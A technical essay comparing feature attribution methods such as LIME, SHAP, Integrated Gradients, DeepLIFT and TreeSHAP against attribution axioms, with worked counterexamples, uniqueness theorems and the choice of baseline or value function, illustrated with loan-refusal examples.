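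Occlusion's attributions can also sum to less than the change in output. With max(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so both get zero although the output rose by 1. Suppose either a bankruptcy or a recent default is enough to give an applicant the lowest possible score. If she has both, occlusion gives each an attribution of zero, so it would be a poor basis for a letter explaining why she was refused.

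LIME fails completeness for a different reason. Its coefficients add up to the difference between the fitted values at the input and at the baseline, and an ordinary regression does not have to match the model at either point. KernelSHAP matches the model at both because it gives infinite weight to the full and empty masks. Any weights that are infinite for those two masks would make LIME complete, although Sarpong and Commey write that only KernelSHAP's do.

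When LIME weights every mask equally, its coefficients are *Banzhaf values*, an alternative to Shapley values that comes from voting theory. The Banzhaf value satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and a form of consistency, but not completeness (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*). The same is true of occlusion. If a user never needs completeness, the other axioms therefore give no reason to prefer Shapley values to occlusion or equally weighted LIME.

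With other weights, LIME can also violate the dummy axiom. Suppose the model is x₁ · x₂, a third feature has no effect, and all three features go from 0 to 1. If we fit a linear model to all eight masks but give the full input twice the weight of the others, the third feature gets 1/24 instead of 0.

The penalty in the original LIME also makes it violate symmetry and linearity. If the user allows only one feature in the explanation of x₁ + x₂, LIME has to drop one of two interchangeable features, which violates symmetry. This also violates linearity, because LIME would have kept each feature when explaining x₁ and x₂ as separate models.

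Sundararajan and colleagues doubt that LIME guarantees sensitivity (a), whereas Sarpong and Commey mark the axiom as satisfied. Whether LIME satisfies it depends on how LIME alters the input. In the ReLU example, if LIME samples only values close to 2, every output is 1 and the feature's coefficient is zero. If its masks set the feature to the baseline, as in the table, the outputs differ and the coefficient is 1.

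### When the explanation depends on how the network was built

To show that DeepLIFT and LRP break implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues use two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output zero, so the two networks compute the same function. Their output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

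In f, the quantity inside the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, with 3 coming from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT's Rescale rule halves these contributions, giving attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the corresponding quantity rises by 1, with 2 coming from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The output also rises by 1, so the attributions are 2 and −1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

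IG avoids the problem because the chain rule holds for slopes, so working back through the layers always gives the slopes of the whole function. Ratios of finite changes do not combine this way when several inputs feed into one unit.

Sarpong and Commey's tables are inconsistent about DeepLIFT. One lists the Rescale version as invariant and another makes this conditional, but the calculation above uses the Rescale rule and shows that it is not invariant. The tables also list DeepLIFT as satisfying dummy, which a linear method can't do if it is not invariant. The network f − g always outputs zero, yet DeepLIFT gives its two features −0.5 and 0.5. DeepLIFT also violates symmetry. If we multiply x₁ by 3 inside both f and g and add f − g to the model x₁ + x₂, the function is still x₁ + x₂, but for the input (1, 1) DeepLIFT gives 0.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂.

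The network f is also a counterexample for *guided backpropagation*, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through each ReLU. When x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But the signal passed back toward x₂ is always negative, so the method discards it and always gives x₂ an attribution of zero, which breaks sensitivity (a).

LRP is invariant in some restricted cases. In ReLU networks without constant terms, one of its standard rules gives the same result as gradient times input, which depends only on the function. Transformers are a harder case because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. You et al. examined AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers that splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors.

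For the product 2 · 3 · 4, AttnLRP's attributions depend on the order of multiplication. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, AttnLRP gives 12 to the third and splits the other 12 equally between the first two, so the attributions are 6, 6 and 12. If the network multiplies the last two first, the attributions are 12, 6 and 6. This also breaks symmetry, because one of three equal inputs would still get twice as much as each of the others.

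You et al. then tested two small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and differed only in which of two matrix products they calculated first. AttnLRP's attributions for the two had a correlation of 0.79, while IG's had a correlation of exactly 1. The order could be changed only because the networks left out the softmax, which standard transformers apply between the two products. The arithmetic proves that the rule breaks the axiom, but the experiment does not measure how much this matters for a real language model.

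The team also compared each method with occlusion. On the digit networks, IG's correlation with occlusion was −0.37, so satisfying invariance did not bring the two close. On the language model BERT, an older version of LRP that sends no credit through the softmax had a correlation of 0.52 with occlusion on one set of texts, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP, but only 0.26 compared with 0.25 on another. You et al. treat closeness to occlusion as accuracy. However, occlusion's contributions can add up to 72 for an output of 24, so it seems better to regard occlusion as one more definition of a contribution.

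### When it depends on how the tree was built

Lenders are more likely to meet this problem in TreeSHAP, which has two versions. The *interventional* version fills in absent features from a sample of customers, independently of the features that are present. The *path-dependent* version uses only the tree. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of the training data that went down it.

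Suppose a tree outputs 1 for applicants with two good ratings and 0 for everyone else. Half of the applicants have a good first rating, half have a good second rating, and 40% have both. For an applicant with two good ratings, the attributions must add up to 0.6, the difference between her output of 1 and the average output of 0.4.

If the tree splits on the first rating first, knowing only that rating gives a value of 0.8, because 80% of the customers in that branch also have a good second rating. Knowing only the second rating gives 0.5, because half of the customers go down each branch at the first split. The Shapley formula then gives 0.45 to the first rating and 0.15 to the second. A tree that splits in the other order computes the same function, but the two attributions are swapped. The interventional version gives 0.3 to each rating for both trees.

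Path-dependent TreeSHAP violates symmetry as well as invariance in this example. It also violates dummy, since a model that subtracts one tree from the other always outputs zero, but its features get attributions of 0.3 and −0.3. The method guarantees zero attribution only for a feature that no tree splits on.

Filom and colleagues built a less tidy pair of trees to answer the objection that training would pick the better one. Their two trees compute the same function and score almost equally well on the usual criteria for choosing splits, so training could produce either. For at least 27% of the data, the top feature depends on which tree is produced. In those cases the output is 1, against an average of 1.74, and the two features' attributions, calculated from their figures, are −0.49 and −0.25 for one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 for the other.

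Sarpong and Commey list TreeSHAP in a single row and mark it as invariant, which is right only for the interventional version. According to Filom and colleagues, this version was the software's default in 2023, but it needs a background sample, and larger samples make it slower. A lender that uses TreeSHAP for refusal letters should check which version it runs.

The path-dependent version was meant to estimate *conditional* Shapley values, which fill in absent features with values typical of customers who match on the present features. Exact conditional values are invariant, but they can violate the dummy axiom, because a feature the model ignores may get a nonzero attribution if it is correlated with one the model uses.

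### What sampling does to the guarantees

KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values only if it uses every mask. If it samples masks instead, it still satisfies completeness, because the regression must match the model at the input and the baseline, but it may violate dummy and symmetry.

We can add the weekday to the earlier model x₁ · x₂ as a third feature that the model ignores, with all three features going from 0 to 1. KernelSHAP might sample only two masks besides the full and empty ones, one with only x₁ switched on and one with only x₂. The output is 0 for both, so x₁ and x₂ each get an attribution of 0. The attributions must sum to 1, so the weekday gets 1. Real software samples many more masks, which makes such an extreme error unlikely, but the weekday's attribution may still not be exactly zero.

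Sampling orderings of the features is safer in this respect. The weekday adds exactly zero in every ordering, so its average is zero however few orderings the software draws. The effects within each ordering also add up to the full change, which preserves completeness. Symmetry holds only in the limit of many orderings, because with a single ordering, whichever of x₁ and x₂ comes later gets all the credit.

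If an engineer computes exact Shapley values or samples orderings, a small nonzero attribution for the weekday means that the model uses it. With sampled masks, the attribution can be nonzero even when the model ignores the weekday, so she should repeat the run with more masks and a different random seed. Sarpong and Commey recommend publishing the number of samples, the seeds and the variance with any sampled attribution.

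## Do the axioms single out one method?

Of the ten methods in the table, only exact Baseline Shapley satisfies every axiom, but a method outside the table could satisfy them too. A *uniqueness theorem* rules this out by proving that only one method can satisfy a given list of axioms. Researchers have published such theorems for both the Shapley value and IG, although the two methods give different attributions.

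### Why Shapley's axioms allow only one answer

Shapley's theorem applies to games where every group of players earns some payoff and the empty group earns nothing. For a prediction, the payoff of a group of features S is f(S) minus the baseline output. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the payoff satisfies dummy, symmetry, completeness and linearity for all such games. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) prove this in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, starting with games so simple that the axioms allow only one division.

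In a *unanimity game*, the payoff is 1 if every member of a particular group R takes part and 0 otherwise, so players outside R make no difference. The proof has four steps.

1. *Dummy*: a player outside R never changes the payoff and therefore gets 0.
2. *Symmetry*: if two members of R are both absent, adding either one alone leaves the payoff at 0. They are interchangeable, so all members of R get equal shares.
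3. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1, so each member of R gets 1 divided by the size of R.
4. *Linearity*: every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with only one possible set of weights. Its shares must be the same weighted sum of the shares from step 3.

Step 4 works because n players can form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, so a game consists of 2ⁿ − 1 payoffs. There are also 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, one for each group, and none of them is a weighted sum of the others. To find the weights, we start with the smallest groups and set each group's weight to its payoff minus the weights of all the smaller groups inside it.

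In the cornfield example, the landlord and either peasant produce 6, so each of these two pairs gets a weight of 6. These weights add up to 12, but all three people together produce only 9, so the group of three gets a weight of −3. Splitting each weight equally among the group's members gives the landlord 6/2 + 6/2 − 3/3 = 5 and each peasant 6/2 − 3/3 = 2. Averaging over the orders of arrival gave the same shares.

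The four steps prove that at most one rule satisfies the axioms. The average over orders of arrival satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does.

Gevaert and Saeys also explain that if we drop symmetry, we could give some orders of arrival more weight than others, or use just one order.

Linearity is a stronger assumption in this proof than its wording suggests. The proof breaks a loan model with five features into 31 unanimity games, each corresponding to an artificial model that outputs 1 only when certain features are switched on. It works out what the axioms require for these artificial models, then uses linearity to combine the results into the refused applicant's attributions. Someone who accepts the axioms only for models that a lender might really train therefore can't use the proof.

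### What the SHAP theorem needs

Lundberg and Lee consider explanations of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is switched on and 0 if it is off, and φᵢ is its attribution. Their theorem states that only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. It relies on a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, who replaced dummy and linearity with a condition much like consistency but kept symmetry. Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry as well, arguing that it follows from consistency.

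Local accuracy, missingness and consistency do not single out one method. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample that always switches the features on in the same order and credits each one with what it adds. If the features in x₁ · x₂ · x₃ go from 0 to 1 in that order, the attributions are 0, 0 and 1. This method satisfies local accuracy and missingness. It is also consistent, because if a feature adds at least as much to every set of features in a new model as it did in the old one, it adds at least as much to the set that comes before it in the order.

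A bachelor's thesis, van Batenburg (2025), *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a similar counterexample and finds the error in Lundberg and Lee's supplementary proof. One step swaps two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds. Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem with these changes:

- Symmetry becomes an assumption, and it applies only to features that are present in the input. Otherwise it can contradict the other conditions. Suppose the second of two features is missing, and either feature alone would raise the output from 0 to 1. Missingness gives the second feature 0, and symmetry then gives the first 0 too, although the output did rise to 1.
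- Consistency compares what a feature adds only to sets of present features.
- Different masks must produce different inputs.
- The weights in the formula depend on the number of present features. With the weights that Lundberg and Lee printed, the attributions can add up to 1 when the output has risen by 2.

The proof requires different masks to produce different inputs, because it must construct a model for every possible game and a model can't give two outputs for one input. If neither the applicant nor the baseline customer has missed a payment, switching the missed-payments feature on or off doesn't change the input, so the lender would have to leave that feature out of the masks before applying the theorem.

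Every version of the theorem assumes a fixed rule for filling in absent features. Lundberg and Lee state the result "for a given simplified input mapping". A different rule produces a different game with its own Shapley value, so the theorem can't determine which of the Shapley values lenders might use is the right one. Van Batenburg's proof covers rules that turn each mask into a single input, as Baseline Shapley does, but as it stands it doesn't cover SHAP's averages over many customers.

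The theorem also does not cover every method with SHAP in its name. Lundberg and Lee's *Deep SHAP* applies the Shapley value to each component of a neural network and combines the results. Sundararajan and Najmi show that its attributions for x₁ · x₂ · x₃ depend on which two features the network multiplies first, as AttnLRP's do.

### The gaps in the IG theorem

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG through a larger family, the *path methods*. A path method follows a route from the baseline to the input on which no feature ever turns back, and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes:

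∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

Here γ(t) is the point the route has reached at time t, and γᵢ′(t) is how fast feature i is changing there. IG uses the straight route.

The argument had two steps. First, path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. Second, IG is the only path method that also satisfies the function version of symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that some averages over several paths, including Baseline Shapley, also satisfy all five axioms. Even the original claim therefore made IG unique only among methods that use a single path.

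Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the first step fails. That step borrows Eric Friedman's cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. The theorem does not apply to neural networks, because their output can fall as a feature rises, and attributions must therefore sometimes be negative.

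The counterexample is a route that doubles back. For the function x₁ · x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), one such route goes around the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), returns to the baseline, and then reaches the input through (1, 0). The formula gives −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. These attributions add up to 1, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But no average of path methods could give x₁ a negative attribution here, because raising x₁ never lowers the output.

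To exclude such methods, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. They prove that a method for smooth models satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and this axiom exactly when it is a path method or an average of path methods. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths don't run along kinks.

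The second step also has a gap. Symmetry applies only to features with equal input values and equal baseline values, so a path can run straight in those cases and curve in all others, satisfying symmetry without being IG's path. Lerma and Lucas gave this counterexample. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain it and try strengthening symmetry, but that does not close the gap.

Adding *scale invariance* closes the gap. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If every feature differs from its baseline value, we can rescale the features so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. Every feature then has the same baseline and input values, so symmetry requires the path to follow the diagonal. Changing back to the original units turns the diagonal into IG's straight line.

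This is the first of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's four characterisations of IG, each a set of conditions that only IG satisfies. In the table, "smooth" means that the model equals its Taylor series near every point. The table's results for ReLU networks hold wherever IG exists.

| Conditions that set IG apart | Other conditions | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Function symmetry and scale invariance | The method uses a single path that never turns back | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
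| Proportionality and scale invariance | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, dummy, linearity, and for ReLU networks also non-decreasing positivity | Smooth models and ReLU networks |
| A rule for products of powers | Attributions for better and better Taylor approximations approach those for the model | Smooth models |

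*Proportionality* requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of (x₁ + x₂)³ with the values 5 and 1. IG divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46. A proportional split seems right for two investors who put money into the same fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for attributions, and few models add up features as different as income and missed payments.

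Under *symmetric monotonicity*, if the slope for income in one model is never greater than the slope for credit use in another, income's attribution per unit of change must not be greater than credit use's. This comparison depends on whether the lender measures income in dollars or thousands of dollars, so the condition is hard to motivate for a loan application. It makes more sense for pixels, which are all measured in the same unit.

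The rule for products of powers divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. If x₁ has exponent 100 and x₂ has exponent 1, x₁ gets 100/101 of the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this fairer than the Shapley value's equal split, which they call naive. However, the rule only restates IG's answer for these products, so anyone who doubts that answer has little reason to accept the rule.

### How two methods can both be unique

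Shapley's theorem covers only games, in which each feature is either on or off. The models x₁ · x₂ · x₃ and x₁ · x₂² · x₃ produce the same game when every feature goes from 0 to 1, so a method that uses only the game must give them the same attributions. The IG theorems cover methods that can also use the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input, where the two models differ.

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods in this larger class satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and the function version of symmetry. For example, any weighted average of IG and Baseline Shapley does. For x₁ · x₂² · x₃, averaging the two equally gives attributions of 7/24, 10/24 and 7/24.

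With the on/off version of symmetry, the same axioms allow only Baseline Shapley, even in the larger class. For example, subtracting x₁ · x₂ · x₃ from x₁ · x₂² · x₃ gives a model that is 0 for every combination of on and off, so its three features are interchangeable and must get equal attributions. Completeness makes these add up to 0, so each is 0. By linearity, the two original models must then have the same attributions, which are 1/3 for each feature. IG instead gives attributions of −1/12, 1/6 and −1/12 for the difference between the models. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether a model's behaviour between the baseline and the input should count.

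Sundararajan and Najmi keep the weaker function version of symmetry, along with dummy and linearity, and add scale invariance and *demand monotonicity*. They claim that these five axioms single out Baseline Shapley, and that replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality singles out IG. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the IG claim has the same gap as the 2017 claim, and that non-decreasing positivity repairs it. The proof for Baseline Shapley also reduces attribution to cost sharing, so the on/off argument is a safer basis for claiming that Baseline Shapley is unique.

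Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising its value in the input never lowers its attribution. IG violates this in the earlier example, where the model outputs the smaller of two ratings, 1 and 3. If the applicant improves the first rating to 4, her score rises from 1 to 3, but that rating's attribution falls from 1 to 0 because the second rating is now the smaller one. Under Baseline Shapley, the first rating's attribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5. A lender who wants to reward improvement would probably prefer Baseline Shapley, while one who wants to know what is holding the score down would prefer IG.

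Baseline Shapley violates proportionality, as the cube shows, so neither method has both properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite a proof from cost sharing that no method satisfies every desirable property. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and suggest using the less common axioms to identify where IG is suitable.

### Nearly linear models leave little choice

When a model is nearly linear, it hardly matters which of these methods we choose. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove this for a large class of methods that satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity. They write a smooth model as its tangent at some point plus a remainder. By linearity, the attributions for the two parts add up to those for the model. The tangent is a sum of one-feature terms, so the axioms fix its attributions completely. If we take the tangent at the input, they are those of gradient times difference.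 Only the attributions for the remainder can vary from method to method. With all features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the length of that vector of attributions is at most

L × d × M / 2

where d is the number of features and M is the model's greatest curvature, measured by the size of its matrix of second derivatives. L describes the method. If two models' outputs never differ by more than 1, the method's attributions for them never differ by more than L. A linear model has no curvature, so the bound is zero.

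For the function x₁ + x₂ + 0.1 · x₁ · x₂, again with both features going from 0 to 1, gradient times difference gives each feature 1.1 and Baseline Shapley gives each 1.05. The two answers are about 0.07 apart. For Baseline Shapley with two features, L is 2, and the curvature here is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees a distance of at most 0.2.

The theorem doesn't cover IG, because no finite L exists for it. For example, the function 0.01 · sin(10,000 · (x₁ − x₂)) stays within 0.01 of zero, but it is so steep at points on the diagonal that IG gives the features 100 and −100. The theorem's conclusion still holds for IG, because IG's formula implies that it is within M√d / 2 of gradient times difference.

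Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending their theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks. But as the smoothed network approaches the real one, its curvature at the kinks increases and the bound grows without limit. The theorem also gives no guarantee for decision trees, whose outputs jump. Lenders use attribution methods mostly for models that are far from linear, and for those models the axioms narrow the choice of method much less.

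Taimeskhanov and Garreau nevertheless think the axioms are too restrictive. If the axioms force methods to resemble gradient times input, those methods may share its faults, such as highlighting the edges in an image regardless of what the model has learnt. The axioms are also hard to adjust. Suppose we wanted the dummy axiom to apply locally, so that a feature gets zero attribution wherever small changes to it have no effect. For a model whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, every attribution would then be zero far above the threshold, but completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1.

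Their alternative keeps linearity and adds a continuity condition: if a sequence of models gets closer to f everywhere, their attributions must approach those for f. The user first chooses the attributions for *indicator functions*, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Any continuous model is approximately a sum of indicator functions for many small boxes, each multiplied by the model's output in its box, so linearity and continuity then determine the model's attributions.

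With two features between 0 and 1, they suggest giving the first feature the box's height if its value lies within the box's width, and 0 otherwise. As the boxes shrink, the first feature's attribution becomes

∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

This is the average output when the first feature keeps its value and the second takes every possible value. Other choices for the boxes give other weighted averages of the model's output, whose weights can be negative. Choosing a method then means choosing the weights for each feature. Baseline Shapley fits this scheme, since it weights the outputs for mixtures of input and baseline, but IG doesn't, because it lacks the required continuity.

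The extra freedom allows a rule to credit a feature that the model ignores. If the model is x₁, for example, this rule gives the second feature 1/2, the average of x₁. An engineer could no longer conclude from a nonzero attribution that the model uses the weekday. The framework also doesn't determine the weights. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show how to check whether the weights suit a chosen measure of quality, but their main result covers linear models for which we already know the important features.

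### What a uniqueness theorem can justify

A uniqueness theorem proves that anyone who wants all the axioms on a list must use a particular method. It supports that method only as far as there are good reasons to want the axioms. If a lender has good reasons for completeness, dummy, linearity and non-decreasing positivity but none for proportionality, those reasons support path methods and their averages in general, but don't favour IG over Baseline Shapley.

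Such a theorem can still help a lender who needs every axiom on the list, because she can stop looking for alternatives. Having several theorems for one method also helps. A lender who rejects proportionality may still accept function symmetry and scale invariance, which single out IG if she wants a single path.

If it seems unacceptable that improving a rating can reduce its attribution to zero, that is evidence against at least one condition in every list that singles out IG. The proof can't settle whether to trust the axioms or our reaction to the example, because that depends on what the attribution is for. A refusal letter may call for different axioms than a search for a broken data feed.

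## What do the axioms leave open about the baseline and absent features?

The uniqueness theorems assume a given baseline and a given rule that defines the model's output when some features are absent. People who accept the same axioms and use the method those axioms single out can therefore get different attributions for the same prediction if they choose different baselines or rules.

### One input, two baselines

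As in the earlier example, IG's attributions for x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1) depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2, because both slopes rise steadily from 0 to 1 along the line and average 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit, because it is the only one that changes and its slope stays at 1.

Both answers satisfy every axiom that IG satisfies, because the axioms only restrict the attributions once we have fixed a baseline. Completeness doesn't rule out either one, since the output is 0 at both baselines and the attributions sum to 1 either way. Function symmetry requires equal attributions from (0, 0) but doesn't apply from (1, 0), where the two features have different baseline values. Switching to Baseline Shapley doesn't help either, because it gives the same two answers.

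### Three ways to fill in absent features

A Shapley method needs a *value function* v(S), the rule that gives the model's output when only the features in a set S count as present. Three are common:

- *Single-baseline*: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)
- *Interventional*: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- *Conditional*: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S means the applicant's values for the features in S, X is a customer drawn at random from the data, and E is the average over such customers. To find the value of the refused applicant's income alone, the single-baseline rule puts her $3,900 into the baseline customer's record and runs the model. The interventional rule puts $3,900 into every customer's record, runs the model on all of them and averages the scores. The conditional rule averages the scores of the customers who already earn $3,900, without changing any records. *A Comparative Study of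 Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) notes that other papers call the interventional version marginal and the conditional version observational.

The interventional and conditional rules agree if the features are independent, because someone's income then gives no information about her other features, but real features are rarely independent.

Interventional Shapley values are also the average of the Baseline Shapley values over all customers, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Random Baseline Shapley. Using the average customer as the single baseline can give different values. Suppose half of the customers are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and the model is again x₁ · x₂. For the input (1, 1), averaging over the customers gives each feature 1/4, while using the average customer, (1/2, 1/2), gives each 3/8. The totals differ because the customers'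 average score is 1/2, but the average customer's score is 1/4.

### A feature the model never uses

The interventional and conditional rules differ most clearly when one feature duplicates another. Suppose the model is f = x₁, a second feature x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and both average zero.

| Features present | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
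| x₂ | 0 | x₁ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

Only the third row differs. If we know only x₂, the interventional rule lets x₁ vary over all customers, so the average output is 0. The conditional rule keeps only customers with this value of x₂, who all have the same value of x₁.

The Shapley value averages over the two possible orders. Under the interventional rule, x₁ adds the whole output in both orders, so it gets all the credit and x₂ gets none. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first adds the whole output and the other adds nothing, so each gets x₁/2 even though the model never uses x₂.

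Weaker correlations have a smaller effect of the same kind. For a linear model of two standardised features with correlation ρ, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives an unused feature's attribution as ρ/2 times its own value times the other feature's coefficient. A correlation of 1 gives the half in the example, and 0.5 gives a quarter.

This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, which guarantees the dummy axiom for the game v and not for the model f, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In the conditional game, x₂ changes v when it is added first, so it isn't a dummy player and the theorem doesn't require its attribution to be zero. But an engineer who wants to know whether the model uses the weekday is asking about f. The interventional and single-baseline rules avoid the problem because, under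 them, a feature that never changes f never changes v either.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used three of the ten features. Conditional Shapley values also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

Conditional attributions also depend on which features we list. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a duplicate to the list can change every feature's share. Take a model that multiplies two independent features, A and B, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. If both are 1, each gets 1/2. If we add an exact copy of B to the list, A gets 2/3, while B and its copy get 1/6 each. The model hasn't changed, but B's credit has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, even counting the copy's share. If B were a protected characteristic, two fairness audits of the same model could report different results if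 only one listed the copy.

Conditional values are linear as long as the list of features stays the same, which also explains an apparent failure of linearity that Sundararajan and Najmi report. In their example, one model uses only y, another uses only x, and a third adds the two outputs. They treat the first two as models with one feature each, and y gets 22.5 in the first model but 13.25 in the third. If we list both features for every model, y gets 11.25 in the first and 2 in the second, which add up to the 13.25 it gets in the third.

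### The many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi's title refers to the many methods whose proponents cite Shapley's theorem but whose results still differ. These methods define different games because some retrain the model on every subset of features, some use a single baseline, and others average over different distributions.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compares four of these games using an imaginary removals company. Half of its job applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. One model recommends every man, and another recommends only men who lift well. Both score a man who lifts well as 1. The table shows the attributions for his sex and his lifting, with a last row added for Baseline Shapley.

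| Where absent features come from | Model 1: sex, lifting | Model 2: sex, lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who match on the present features (conditional) | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| All applicants (interventional) | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| All applicants, with each feature drawn separately | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| All combinations equally often | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| One woman who doesn't lift well (single baseline) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

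The first model selects only on sex, yet the attribution for sex ranges from 0.05 to 1. It is small in the first three rows because 90% of the applicants are men, so the average score is already 0.9 and only 0.1 is left to attribute. The conditional version also assigns half of that 0.1 to lifting, because every applicant who lifts well is a man. An auditor who saw only those two attributions might conclude that the model gave sex and strength equal weight.

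The second model treats its two features alike, but most versions give lifting far more credit because good lifters are rarer than men. Janzing and colleagues defend results like this, arguing that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual prediction. Their argument is reasonable if the question is why this man scored above the average applicant, but it doesn't show whether a rejected woman's sex mattered.

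### True to the model or true to the data?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because it is hard to calculate, they approximated it with the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional function is the correct definition, and that approximating the conditional values more closely would make SHAP worse.

Their argument distinguishes an applicant's real income from the number in the model's income field. Her real income has causes and effects in the world, and it may be related to how much credit she uses. But the score depends only on what is in the fields, and anyone running the model can change the income field and leave the others alone. The interventional value is the effect of setting some fields while the others vary as they normally do, so we can calculate it without knowing how income and credit use affect each other in the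 world.

Rozenfeld gives another argument against conditional values. For two correlated features, he shows that these values are the average of what you would get by assuming that the first feature causes the second and what you would get by assuming the reverse. The two assumptions can't both be right, and both are wrong if something else causes both features.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that how to treat absent features depends on the purpose of the explanation. In their view, an applicant who wants to understand a bank's decision needs attributions that are true to the model, while a scientist looking for a mechanism in nature needs ones that are true to the data.

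They tested the first half of this claim on a logistic regression that predicts defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression a feature's interventional attribution is exactly the amount by which the log odds change when that feature moves to its average. The test confirms what the attributions measure, but it doesn't show that real applicants could make those changes.

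Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because a gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through its correlation with one it had kept. The dummy axiom is a disadvantage here, since a scientist doesn't care which of the correlated genes the lasso happened to keep. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that she could also fit a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

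In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues make a broader case for conditional values. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the average interventional attribution for sex fell to zero. The conditional attributions were similar for both networks. The interventional result correctly shows that the network had stopped using the sex field, but the conditional result would show a regulator concerned with outcomes that little had changed.

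If x₂ always equals x₁, each real customer gets the same score from the model f = x₁ as from the model g = x₂. Conditional values give each feature half the credit in both models. Interventional values give all the credit to x₁ in f and all of it to x₂ in g.

No method can have both advantages. The dummy axiom gives x₂ zero attribution in f and x₁ zero attribution in g. If the method must also give the same attributions to models that agree on all real customers, both features get zero in both models. That violates completeness for any customer whose score differs from the average. Implementation invariance applies only to models that agree on every possible input, including inputs that no real customer has, so it doesn't cause this conflict.

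### Inputs that cannot exist

Interventional values have their own weakness because they require running the model on combinations of features that never occur. Rozenfeld gives the example of a 15-year-old with a driving licence. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing only the third almost always breaks that relationship, so the attributions depend on how the model behaves where it had no training data. Baseline Shapley and occlusion have the same problem. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, a 2022 paper, describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels a dog. When the method blacks out pixels to explain a real picture of a dog, this tendency would distort the result.

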